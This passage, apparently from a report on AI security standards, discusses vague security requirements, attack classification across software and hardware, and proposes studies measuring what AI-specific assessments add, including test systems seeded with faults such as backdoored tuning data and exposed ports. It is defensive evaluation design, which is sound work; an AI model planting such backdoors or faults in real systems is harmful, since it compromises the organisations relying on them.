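The most convincing result is that vague wording lets two companies follow the same document and end up with different protection. This problem is not limited to AI. In 2020, Stevens and colleagues, whose method Madhavan and colleagues adapted, found 148 issues in three general digital security standards. The audit by Madhavan and colleagues supports writing requirements that an assessor can test, whatever part of the system they concern. It cannot show which layer to add, because it sorts problems by causes such as missing detail, not by part of the system.

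A comparison by layer would need a common way to classify attacks. *SoK* (2024), a survey of threats to AI systems built from several components, found no such scheme for attacks across software and hardware. It recommends scoring attacks by how sensitive the target is and what the attacker needs, so that an attack over the internet would rank above one that requires physical access. *AI Security Priorities* (July 2026), a research agenda, still lists which components to secure, what threatens them and how much protection they need as questions that standards must answer.

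### Measuring what an extra layer adds

The most direct study would be a randomised trial. Researchers would recruit companies that were about to have a general assessment and randomly choose half to have their AI layers assessed as well. The other half could have their AI layers assessed a year later, so that no company missed out. The first group would fix the problems its assessors found. Testers who did not know which group each company was in would then attack both groups, using the same methods for the same amount of time.

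Successful test attacks would be a better measure than real breaches, which are so rare that studying them would take a long time. If the AI assessment halved the yearly breach rate from 0.38% to 0.19%, researchers would need roughly 12,000 companies in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard. If testers could break into 60% of the systems in one group and 30% in the other, about 40 companies in each would be enough. Both sets of rates are invented for illustration.

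The trial would have to record results separately for the model, the platform and the accelerators. Otherwise, a large benefit from closing open ports on a training cluster could make the hardware checks look useful even if they had found nothing.

A cheaper study could use test systems with known faults. Researchers might set up copies of deployment B and plant a different fault in each, such as tuning data with a backdoor, a serving program with an exposed internal port, or a shared GPU with error correction off. One team of assessors would use only the general requirements, and another would use the AI requirements as well. Comparing the faults each team found would show what the AI requirements added. Each team should also examine some copies without faults, because otherwise an assessor who reported faults in every copy would get a perfect score.

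The researchers could separate the effect of the requirements from the effect of the assessors' expertise by giving the general requirements to some assessors who know machine learning and the AI requirements to some who do not. If the experts found the planted faults with either list, training assessors would be a better use of money than writing more requirements.
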